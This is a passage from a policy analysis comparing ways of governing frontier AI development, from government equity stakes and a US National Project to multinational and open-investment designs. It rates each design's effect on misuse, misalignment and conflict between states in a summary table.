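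The Common Dreams article instead proposes that Congress postpone Anthropic's and OpenAI's public share offerings until there is a system of licensing, independent testing and liability. Once millions of people own the shares, more voters will lose money if a regulator halts a training run. Bostrom counts on this effect to protect AI companies from expropriation. The same shareholders might also resist a pause that the companies' own safety researchers recommended.

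### How the designs compare

Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures on each of their main risks. Compared with light government regulation, they think nationalisation through a US National Project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low. The risk of losing control would stay high, and the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime would each rise from medium to high.

The ratings are the judgements of two people who want an international halt, the only option they rate as having a low risk of loss of control. They also define the project as one that races. A government that merged the laboratories and then slowed them down might deserve a better rating for misalignment, and perhaps for war.

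The table below compares each design with having several private companies operate under the rules of late 2026. Each entry gives a judgement based on the arguments above, then what would change it.

| Design | Outsider misuse | Insider misuse | Misalignment | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stakes | Little change; falls if the stake comes with security duties | Rises slightly; little change if the government has no say over how the models are used | Little change; falls if a veto covers training, rises if officials protect their investment | Little change; rises if officials use the stake to speed up a race |
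| US National Project | Falls; less so if the project attracts spies it can't keep out | Rises a lot; less so if Congress and the courts can still inspect and restrain it | May rise; falls if the government uses its lead to slow down | Rises; less so if Washington offers inspections and a treaty |
| Centralised project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards | Falls; less so if staff leak its secrets | Rises; less so if somebody independent can also veto abusive uses | Falls; little change if the president can override or replace the board | Rises; less so if its research on verification leads to an agreement |
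| Forethought's multinational project | Falls; less so if sharing the work among countries makes theft easier | Rises less than under one government; more if Washington can ignore its partners | Falls; little change if the United States alone decides when to train | Falls among members, but may rise with China; falls more widely if China joins |
| Open global investment | Little change; falls if the host government requires strong security | Little change with several companies; rises if one company dominates | Little change; falls if the host government sets strict rules for training | Falls; little change if rivals don't trust their shares |
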